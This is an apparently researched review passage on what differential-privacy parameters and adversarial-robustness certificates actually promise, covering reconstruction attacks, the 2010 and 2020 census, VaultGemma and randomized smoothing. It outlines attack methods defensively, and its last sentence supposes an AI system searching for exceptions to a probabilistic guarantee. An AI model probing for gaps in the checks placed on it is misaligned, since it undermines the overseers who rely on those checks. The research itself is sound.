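This more exact calculation can greatly reduce the noise needed. Kulynych and colleagues trained a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 percentage points over blind guessing. With the noise required under an older analysis based on Rényi differential privacy, the model's accuracy was 52%. With their analysis, less noise was needed to meet the same limit, and accuracy was 70%. For the state-level results of the 2020 US census, they lowered the upper bound on an attacker's gain from 73 percentage points to 52.

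Both of those results hold for any κ, because they take the worst case over all blind guesses. An organisation could claim much lower risks by assuming a small κ, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that this invites "privacy theater". For example, an attacker's chance of guessing someone's illness may be 1 in 10,000 if he knows only how common the illness is, but far higher if he knows her age and clinic.

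Attacks on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate a real dataset) also show a gap between measured and guaranteed protection. *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) tests fourteen attacks on thirteen methods for producing synthetic or de-identified tables. The attacker knew a few facts about each person, such as age, sex and education, and used the released table to predict the person's other attributes.

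Six of the methods were differentially private. On census-style data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 added 5.7 to 11.4 points to the attacks' average score on a 100-point scale. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to +3.4 points. Golob and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited range of patterns that each method can reproduce. Once a method has captured those patterns, reducing the noise hardly helps an attacker fill in a whole record. They describe the plateau as "measured, not promised", because the proved bound at ε = 1,000 is worthless. They also cite a study in which membership inference against two of these methods kept improving up to ε = 1,000.

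Most of what the attacks recovered came from general patterns. Against one private method at ε = 1,000, the attacks scored 59.9 when predicting the incomes of people in the original data and 58.9 for similar people outside it. A correct prediction can still harm someone, but removing that person's record would have done little to prevent the harm.

Guarding only against reconstruction is reasonable when membership is public or harmless and the secret would be hard to guess even for someone who knows the person well. A private photo may qualify, but a diagnosis, a vote or a salary band usually doesn't, because there are too few possible answers.

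### An attacker who knows less

A hospital might train a model on patient records that never leave the building, then share the model with outsiders. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model*, studied membership inference by an attacker who has never seen the target's record. The attacker still knows the algorithm and may even choose the rest of the dataset, so he can calculate what the output should look like without the record, but not with it.

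Suppose the output is a single number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the target's record shifts it by 1. An attacker who has the record knows whether the shift is up or down, so at a 1% false-positive rate he can detect the record 9.2% of the time. Without the record, he has to treat unusually high and unusually low results alike, and his detection rate falls to 5.8% at the same false-positive rate.

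The protection improves when the output contains many numbers. If the same shift could point in any direction across 1,000 parameters, each with the same noise, the detection rate is only about 1.1%, hardly better than random guessing. But an attacker who chooses the rest of the data may be able to force the whole shift onto one parameter, so Kaissis and colleagues mostly rely on the one-parameter figures.

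This guarantee no longer holds if an attacker gains new side information. Suppose that two years later, someone obtains the patient's record through a breach at her insurer. He can work out which way her record would have shifted the model and test a saved copy for a shift in that direction. His detection rate returns to 9.2%, even though the hospital has released nothing new. Kaissis and colleagues prove that the rate can go no higher, because the ordinary differential privacy guarantee still holds.

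A second release can also give the attacker side information, so the new guarantee doesn't simply add up across releases when the results of one influence the design of the next. Kaissis and colleagues point out that this is true of every privacy definition that assumes the attacker's knowledge is limited. They can still add up the privacy losses from a training run whose settings are fixed in advance.

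Kaissis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 1 and got 67% accuracy. When they reduced the noise until the less-informed attacker faced the same error rates that the strong attacker faces at ε = 1, accuracy rose to 81%. The improvement comes entirely from the lower noise, so the second classifier no longer satisfies ε = 1 against an attacker who has the record. They suggest publishing both guarantees so that people can see how much protection would remain after a leak.

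An attacker may instead know the target's record but not who else is in the data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has a list of people twice as long as the dataset, and that the dataset contains a random half of them. The attacker cannot tell whether an unusual output is due to the target or to some of the others, so the others' records act as extra noise.

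Lowy and colleagues applied this to the exponential mechanism, which picks one result from a list and favours those that fit the data well. At ε = 7.5, the worst-case guarantee allows an attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time. For certain populations, they found that the less-informed attacker could be right at most 52.5% of the time. Protection was best when people in the data resembled one another and worse when there were outliers. This helps explain why large values of ε stop practical attacks. Real attackers are unsure about the rest of the data, and real datasets can be easier to protect than the worst conceivable one.

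The weaker guarantee may not be an adequate substitute for differential privacy. Lowy and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy their weaker definition without satisfying differential privacy for any finite ε. With datasets of six records, their parameter can be below 0.08, which suggests strong privacy, even though no finite ε limits what an attacker who knows the other five records can learn about the sixth.

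An assumption about what attackers know has to remain true for as long as the data are sensitive, which for medical records can be a lifetime. Desfontaines suggests lowering ε after a successful attack, which protects later releases, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Assuming a weaker attacker is therefore safer for understanding the likely risk than for justifying less noise, unless the resulting ε would be acceptable without that assumption.

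### An attacker who sees only the finished model

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD treats the noisy gradient from every step as public. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes that such proofs also assume the attacker has information that is "not realistically available", such as the sum of all the other examples' gradients. Developers often publish only the finished model. Researchers have therefore hoped to prove a smaller ε for the same training run by assuming that the intermediate models stay secret, which they call the hidden-state setting.

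There is little room to improve the standard privacy guarantee for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) points out that attackers who see every step of training can already achieve the highest success rate that the standard proof allows, so more careful calculation cannot lower the privacy bound ε for them.

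The hope has a sound basis for convex losses. A loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and a convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. If two training runs use the same data and noise, except that one of them uses Alice's record once, her record pushes the two models slightly apart. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the key lemma that if the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a gradient step never moves two models further apart. Each later step also adds new noise. If the later steps leave distances unchanged, then after 100 of them the accumulated noise has ten times the spread of one step's noise, while the gap caused by Alice's record is the same size as before.

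*An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) reviews several proofs that build on this idea. Feldman and colleagues showed in 2018 that withholding the intermediate models improves privacy for smooth convex loss functions. Altschuler and Talwar showed in 2022 that the total privacy loss stops growing after an initial period if these functions also have limited slope and the parameters stay within a bounded region. Under the standard analysis, it keeps growing with every step.

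Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, with many valleys. Two nearly identical models on either side of a ridge can move into different valleys, so the effect of one record can grow during training. The argument that relies on convexity no longer works, although another might.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed that no argument can cover every loss. The proof constructs a loss that stores the history of training in the model. At each step, the loss reads the current parameter, calculates how strongly the latest noisy value suggests that the target's record is present, and adds the result to a running score. It keeps the score in the tens digit and above, where the noise is too small to disturb it. The finished model therefore contains all the evidence that an attacker could have collected by watching every step.

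Annamalai trained models with this loss 10,000 times, half of them with the target's record and half without. At ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, the measured leakage from the finished model matched the full bound. The set-up is very artificial. The dataset contained ten billion zeros because DP-SGD limits how much any one example can change the model. The result shows that hiding the intermediate models doesn't always help, but not whether it helps with commonly used losses.

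Cebere and colleagues tested whether hiding the intermediate training steps reduces leakage, using audits, which run attacks to measure how much a system leaks. Their attacker chose in advance the gradients that a training record might produce, rather than the record itself. When these gradients entered every step, the finished model leaked as much as the whole sequence of steps, so hiding the steps gave no benefit. To see why, suppose every gradient has size $C$ and pushes the model in the same direction, and each step adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. After $T$ steps, the pushes add up to $TC$, while the noise has grown only to $\sqrt{T}\sigma C$. Their ratio, $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, is the same as an attacker would get by combining all the separate steps.

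The results were more favourable when only some steps used the target's gradient, as happens with random batches. If batches were large compared with the noise, an attacker who also designed the loss could still reach the full bound. If batches were small compared with the noise, Cebere and colleagues found strong evidence that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy, though by less than in the convex case. This is not a proof, and a better attack might close the gap. One existing proof for non-convex losses requires either keeping the parameters within a bounded region or shrinking them strongly during training, which Cebere and colleagues consider unrealistic for large neural networks.

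A developer can rely on a hidden-state guarantee when the intermediate models stay secret and the proof covers the loss, step size and other settings used in training. Logistic regression, a simple and widely used convex method, can meet these conditions. The secrecy condition fails if the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints. It also fails in many forms of federated learning, where participants jointly train a shared model and see its updates during training. For an ordinary neural network, it is safer to report the standard ε, even if the finished model probably leaks less than that figure suggests.

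## Can a small privacy number hide a narrow promise?

An organisation can calculate ε correctly, against the strongest attacker, and still promise very little. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, argue that ε has no meaning until the organisation has answered four other questions. With ε as the fifth, they are:

- Who is eligible for protection? The answer is a set of possible datasets at some stage of processing. A guarantee might cover people's original answers to a survey, or only the file that remains after staff have corrected errors and filled gaps.
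- Where does the protection extend? If an agency publishes some totals exactly, an attacker can rule out every dataset with different totals. The guarantee can then compare only datasets that agree on them. Bailie and colleagues call these exact statistics invariants.
- What is the granularity? This is the unit of protection, such as a person, a household or a single message.
- How does the guarantee measure a change in the output? Pure differential privacy takes the largest ratio between two probabilities, while the relaxed definitions use milder measures.
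- How much change does it allow? This is ε.

The five answers fit into one inequality. For every two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that agree on the invariants, a mechanism $M$ must satisfy

$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le \varepsilon \cdot d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ counts the units in which the datasets differ and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions of outputs are. Epsilon is therefore a rate, and anyone who redefines $d$ or $D$, or exempts some pairs of datasets, can lower it without adding any noise. The messaging company in the first section, for example, could advertise ε = 0.5 per message, although its bound for a user with twenty messages was 10.

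Bailie and colleagues also describe a program that prints the same table whatever data it receives, so its ε is zero. If the programmer copied that table from the confidential data, ε is still zero, even though the program publishes the data exactly. The proof doesn't cover what the programmer learned from the records before writing the program. To avoid this problem, the US Census Bureau designed its 2020 privacy system using data from 2010.

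### The 2010 and 2020 censuses

In the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the bureau relied mainly on data swapping. It picked a small share of households, favouring unusual ones, and swapped their locations with those of similar households in the same wider area. The households' answers stayed the same, but a reader of the table for a city block could not be sure that a household listed there really lived on that block.

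The bureau has never published the full method, and some of its known details rule out pure differential privacy. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, therefore analysed a close imitation. Their algorithm groups households by state and size, picks each household with probability $p$, and shuffles the locations of the picked households within each group. They prove that for $p$ up to 50%, it satisfies pure differential privacy with

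$$\varepsilon = \ln(b+1) - \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $b$ is the number of households in the largest group. With 3.65 million households in that group and a swap rate of 2% to 4%, the range reported for 2010, ε is between 18.3 and 19.

This guarantee compares only datasets that agree on everything swapping leaves unchanged. They must have the same number of households of each size on every block, and they must match on every state-level table of people's characteristics, however detailed. The real 2010 method also left the number of adults and the number of children on each block unchanged.

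For 2020, the bureau added Gaussian noise to its tables, then adjusted the main ones to make a few statistics exact again. These are each state's population, which the Constitution requires, and each block's number of housing units and number of occupied group quarters of each type, such as prisons and student residences. The main 2020 products together have ε = 126.78 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Swapping looks nearly seven times as strong judged by ε alone, and its guarantee is also stronger in that it covers whole households and has no δ. But each method's ε becomes infinite if its guarantee has to hold with even one of its invariants removed. The comparison therefore depends on how much the invariants reveal, which ε does not measure.

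Bailie and colleagues apply their algorithm to the 2020 population to show how misleading this can be. A block group in the table is a cluster of neighbouring blocks.

| Where households can swap | Swap rate | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Between counties in the same state | 5% | 19.36 |
| Between counties in the same state | 50% | 16.42 |
| Between blocks in the same block group, with households of the same size | 5% | 11.37 |
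| Between blocks in the same block group, with households of the same size | 50% | 8.42 |

Moving 5% of households a few streets away gives a smaller ε than moving half of them across a state. Moving households within smaller groups leaves more statistics exact, so the guarantee protects less. If every group contains a single household, nothing can move, and the algorithm publishes the confidential file unchanged with ε = 0.

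The invariants and lightly altered tables from the 2010 census revealed a great deal. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to recover individual records from 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. Some blocks could be reconstructed without special software. For example, one block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gave his race, another gave his sex and age band, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic.

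For larger blocks, a computer searched for a list of residents that would reproduce all the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents' sexes, age bands, races and ethnicities matched the tables. An attacker can confirm that the list is unique from public data alone.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so any one of them proves little. Abowd and colleagues answer by calculating how much two valid reconstructions can differ. In those 70% of blocks, they cannot differ at all on these five characteristics. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records can differ, and only in race or ethnicity. This refutes the objection for the 97 million people, though not for everyone.

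The reconstructed records come from the file after swapping, so some households are in the wrong place. But so few were swapped that the records were still useful to an attacker. Abowd and colleagues matched them by block, sex and age to files that identified people. They could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people whose answer differed from the most common one on their block. If these people's own records had been left out of the tables, an attacker guessing the most common answer would have been wrong about all of them. Bailie and colleagues note that a real attacker could not check which inferences were right.

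In the bureau's tests, swapping half of all households protected people from reconstruction about as well as the 2020 system did. Bailie and colleagues put ε at about 15 for that rate of swapping and about 53 for the 2020 tables. The bureau swapped only 2% to 4% of households in 2010, so the 2010 data were probably easier to reconstruct than the 2020 data, even though their ε was smaller.

Even so, 126.78 is a weak guarantee. On its own, it would allow an attacker to become practically certain about anyone. A smaller number, 19.61, is also cited for the 2020 census, but it covers only one product, the redistricting data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* announced it in 2021, with 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing. The redistricting data account for less than 5% of the total ρ, the quantity that the bureau adds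 up across releases. Even 19.61 seemed too high to Steven Ruggles, a critic of the new system, who said in the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless".

### When one person counts as several units

Even the full 2020 figure doesn't fully cover people whose records were copied to fill in missing ones, because the bureau's guarantee protects one record in the finished file, not one person. If the bureau copied a woman's record once, changing her answers would change two records, and Bailie and colleagues calculate that her ε would be at least 364.

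Any guarantee for one unit implies a weaker guarantee for a group of units, a property known as group privacy. Under pure differential privacy, a group of $k$ units has a total of $k\varepsilon$. With a positive δ, replacing the units one at a time and applying the definition at each step gives

$$P[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D_k) \in S] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right),$$

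where $D_0$ and $D_k$ differ in all $k$ units. The δ term grows exponentially with the size of the group.

This matters for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They built these sequences by joining short documents and splitting long ones. They also sampled some sources more often than others. Documents from most sources were used fewer than three times, but the maximum was seven, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

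If each of the seven copies of a document fits inside one sequence, the group rule gives ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the document. Setting δ aside, an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion that a sequence was in the training data can become at most 45% certain if ε = 2. At ε = 14, the limit is above 99.99%. If a person's information is spread over thirteen or more sequences, the δ term exceeds 1 and the rule no longer guarantees anything. A direct analysis of the training noise could give a better bound, but Sinha and colleagues report only the guarantee for single sequences.

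They also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text. They took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had memorised some text, but they found none in VaultGemma. With no matches in a million samples, the true rate for passages chosen this way is probably below three in a million. This rate is an average, so it could be higher for documents that appear seven times in the training data.

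The privacy guarantee greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, not private | GPT-2, from 2019, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11% | 40% | 6% |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall performance to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that it also invents more facts. When they asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, about 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, even though the articles used to check the claims were written after GPT-2's training ended.

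Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. When ε was 13 or less, the model failed to learn a fact even if it appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. If each appearance counts as one unit, the group rule gives ε = 780 for 60 copies, a bound too weak to rule out the model learning the fact. A useless bound for a group therefore does not mean that the group's information leaks. This is limited evidence about VaultGemma, though, because GPT-2 is a small model and the facts were artificial.

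Protecting single sequences is enough for a secret that appears in only one short passage, such as a phone number posted once in a forum. It suits open web text reasonably well, because a developer can rarely tell which passages concern the same person. It works poorly for emails or chat logs, where one user may have written thousands of passages about the same illness or divorce. User accounts link those passages, so the developer can instead protect all of a person's passages as a unit.

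### Private fine-tuning on public data

Most developers who want a private language model take a model pretrained on web text without differential privacy, then add differential privacy when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. In the terms of Bailie and colleagues, the developer has narrowed who is eligible for protection.

Florian Tramèr and colleagues raised this objection in 2024, and Sinha and colleagues repeat it. Web text contains personal information that people never agreed to share with a model, and the model may have memorised some of it before the private stage begins. Calling the resulting model "private" then creates a false sense of security. The risk is greater when the developer publishes the model's weights, because attackers can examine them freely.

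Private fine-tuning does not seem to remove what a model learned in pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available model, with and without differential privacy, and found no significant difference in how accurately the two versions wrote about topics from the pretraining data. The test measured encyclopedic knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about names and addresses.

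The guarantee can also fail to protect the fine-tuning data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient records with ε = 1 per patient, but some of the records had already leaked onto the web and ended up in the pretraining data. The model may repeat those records no matter how much noise the hospital adds. To avoid such overlap, Ramesh and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after GPT-J's pretraining data were collected.

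Private fine-tuning is still a sensible choice when the sensitive records exist only in the fine-tuning set. It gives the hospital's patients real protection in that case, but the guarantee doesn't cover people whose data were in the pretraining text.

### How to read a published epsilon

Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* collects the privacy parameters of dozens of projects. Even a few of these projects show how much the units vary.

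| Release | ε | What this ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn statistics for advertisers | 0.15 | One user, in one query |
| Google data on urban mobility | 0.66 | Whether one user travelled between two particular areas in one week |
| Google Community Mobility Reports | 2.64 | One user's data for one day |
| Israel's data on births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Apple's discovery of new words | 16 | One user's data for one day |

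LinkedIn's figure is the smallest, but an advertiser can ask many questions, up to a monthly total of 34.9 for each analyst. Google's 2.64 covers a single day, so simple addition gives about 79 for a month. Apple's 16 is high, but the phone adds the noise before sending anything, so users don't have to trust Apple with the original data. Desfontaines warns against using the list to rank organisations.

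Readers can easily misunderstand a guarantee when its unit is missing. Google's original paper on urban mobility did not state the unit explicitly, so readers could have thought that ε = 0.66 covered everything about a user. The team published a clarification after other researchers pointed this out.

NIST intends its guidelines, SP 800-226, for people who have to judge privacy claims, such as a vendor's claim that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) explains that, under the guidelines, evaluators should look beyond ε to other choices that affect protection, including the unit of protection and whether a trusted organisation or each person's device adds the noise.

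Nanayakkara and colleagues combined this advice with other sources to design a standard disclosure card for a public registry. A complete card lists the version of differential privacy, the data it covers, any statistics published without protection, the unit, the parameters and whom people must trust. It also explains how privacy losses add up across releases and what anyone did with the data before adding noise. The sixteen practitioners who tried a prototype were enthusiastic but worried about the effort and risk of making these choices public.

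To encourage participation, the proposal has three levels of disclosure. The lowest requires neither ε nor the unit. The middle level requires both, but listing unprotected statistics is recommended only at the highest level. A middle-level card for swapping like that used in 2010 could therefore show pure differential privacy for households with ε between 18 and 19, without mentioning that the exact counts for every block are unprotected.

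## What does a robustness certificate rule out, and do attackers stay within it?

A robustness certificate covers changes to an input up to a certain distance, much as a privacy guarantee covers changes to one unit of data. Researchers began working on certificates because image classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. A neural network may label a photograph of a cat as a toaster after an alteration that a person wouldn't notice. Attackers usually find these alterations by calculating how each pixel affects the network's scores, then changing all the pixels slightly in the directions that push the scores toward a wrong answer.

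At first, researchers defended against the attacks they knew about. In Cullen and colleagues' account, defenders beat single-step attacks by adding attacked images to the training data. Attackers then switched to attacks that take several smaller steps, defenders responded with a new training method, and attackers broke that too.

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an image up to a certain length, called the certified radius, will alter the classifier's label, however the attacker searches for one. Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's label is correct and certified at a given radius.

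### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each part of a network could take if an attacker changed the input. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. It calculates

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad s = h_1 + h_2 - 0.9,$$

and answers "cat" if the score $s$ is positive. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05.

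1. Replace each input with an interval. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and $x_2$ lies between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of each quantity in the next layer. This puts $h_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and $h_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Continue to the output. The score lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

The score can't become negative, so the answer "cat" is certified. With more than two classes, the lowest possible score of the winning class must exceed the highest possible score of every other class.

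If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the same steps put the score between −0.1 and 0.7, so the method gives no certificate. But the answer is still safe, because for these inputs the score equals $2x_1 - 0.9$, which never falls below 0.1. The method's bounds are too loose because it uses the smallest $x_2$ to bound $h_1$ and the largest to bound $h_2$, and $x_2$ can't be both at once.

These errors build up from layer to layer, so developers have to train the network to keep its intervals narrow, which lowers its accuracy. A related technique, convex relaxation, usually gives tighter bounds, but Cullen and colleagues consider both techniques infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data. Progress has been slow even on small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best results so far for networks built from the $\max(0, \cdot)$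 function, with an average gain of 0.37 percentage points over earlier methods.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't require looking inside the network. It takes any classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, which is a new classifier called the smoothed classifier. The idea came from differential privacy, and an early version was called PixelDP. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small shift of the image can change $f$'s answer completely but can't change the distribution of noisy copies much.

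*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works out exactly how large a shift is safe. Suppose $f$ answers "cat" on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$, all the noisy copies shift with it. Nobody knows the shape of the region where $f$ answers "cat", so the proof assumes the shape that loses the most "cat" answers under the shift. That shape is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift.

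Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse. For the "cat" side to contain a share $p$ of the cloud, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the original image. The shift uses up $r$ of this distance, so the remaining share of "cat" votes is

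$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as $r$ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The argument essentially uses the bell-curve task from Gaussian differential privacy, with μ = r/σ. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can follow from $p$ alone.

With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. This is small for the 224 by 224 colour image from the first section, which has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly across the image alters each value by 0.003, about three-quarters of one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer values. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could move one value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

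### What the vote can and cannot guarantee

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to find the likely winner, then on 100,000 more to estimate how often it wins. From these they calculate a lower limit for $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and use it in the formula. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

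Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance would take many more noisy copies. The first point has some force, since an organisation that certifies 50,000 images at this level could expect up to 50 false certificates. The second seems overstated. If 99% of 100,000 copies agree, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion without adding copies shrinks the certified radius by less than 2%. The defender also draws the noise after receiving the image, so an attacker can't prepare an image for an unlucky draw. These figures assume exact arithmetic, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) points out, but real computers round their results.

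A more serious practical problem is computing time. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 such images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the votes, then correcting the predictions with a statistical method called conformal calibration. In its standard form, this method is reliable on average over inputs that resemble a calibration sample. That would be a much weaker guarantee, because an attacker can choose inputs that don't resemble the sample but can't control the defender's noise.

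The certificate also doesn't cover the original network, $f$. An organisation that certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys $f$ alone to save time has no guarantee. Running the vote with fewer copies keeps the guarantee and is much faster, but the system declines to answer more often because more votes are too close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per image, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified ball by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate rules out a change of answer there, but the system may often give no answer.

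### How much can researchers certify now?

A larger σ adds more noise, which allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Recent methods therefore clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. They use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about $f$, so the cleaning step can count as part of $f$.

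Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images still differ from real photographs because the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately. They searched for the estimation errors that most disrupt the classifier and trained the classifier on them. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained one network to clean and classify images in a single pass. Its smaller version cuts the time per image to 6 to 53 seconds, depending on the number of copies.

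The strongest deterministic results come from limiting how fast a network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $Kd$, where $K$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, then an input with score $s$ keeps its answer within a distance $|s|/K$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$, but usually one far too large to be useful. Hu and colleagues therefore built a network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations and shifts of the internal values, so that $K$ is 1. This let them scale the approach to two billion parameters.

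| ImageNet results | Certificate | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Smoothing | 49% | 37% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothing | 64% | 51% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Smoothing | 74% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Deterministic | not reported | 22% |

The 64% at radius 1 is the highest of these figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so it could easily be off by nine points in either direction. Lei and colleagues certified 500. The two teams' scores also aren't directly comparable, because the teams report very different results for the same earlier diffusion method at radius 1, 54% and 41%. Diffusion-based smoothing still seems to be ahead in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method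 that is 9 to 12 times faster, but less accurate on ImageNet than the best diffusion methods.

The deterministic guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. When Hu and colleagues trained their network for radius 1, it labelled only 41% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79% for Hedayatnia and colleagues. A separately trained version labelled 57% of unaltered images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 41% at the much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Smoothing more than doubles the certified accuracy at radius 1, but its guarantee has a failure probability, which the defender can make negligible. A defender with enough computing power therefore gives up very little protection by using smoothing instead.

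Even so, a score of 64% means that the classifier gets 36 in 100 images wrong or can't certify them at that radius. An attacker who can choose the image can pick one of these, though some may be safe anyway.

### When most changes are harmless

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed a weaker target. They choose a probability distribution over the allowed changes δ and a tolerance ρ. A classifier $h$ is then robust at an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ if

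$$P_{\delta}\left[h(x+\delta) \ne y\right] \le \rho.$$

With ρ = 0.01, for instance, at least 99% of the changes must leave the answer correct. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. In the high-dimensional settings they analysed, a classifier can meet this weaker target without losing accuracy on unaltered data. It also needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness can need arbitrarily many. Control engineers have long used similar ideas, such as requiring a controller to respect a limit with high probability instead of always.

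This makes sense for a camera on a factory line, where vibration and electrical noise disturb the image but nobody chooses the disturbance to fool the classifier. If one disturbance in 10,000 causes an error, the factory can estimate how many errors to expect and decide whether that number is acceptable. But the distribution must resemble the real disturbances. Independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of fog, which changes the whole image at once.

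The guarantee can be almost worthless against an attacker who searches for exceptions. Suppose an image with 150,528 values lies only 0.01 from a flat boundary between "cat" and "toaster", and the allowed changes are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. In so many dimensions, a random change is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary. Only about one in 20,000 crosses it, so the classifier meets a tolerance of ρ = 0.0001. But an attacker who calculates the right direction can cross the boundary with a change of length just over 0.01, about 1% of the allowed maximum. The same weakness matters if an AI system might itself search for exceptions.

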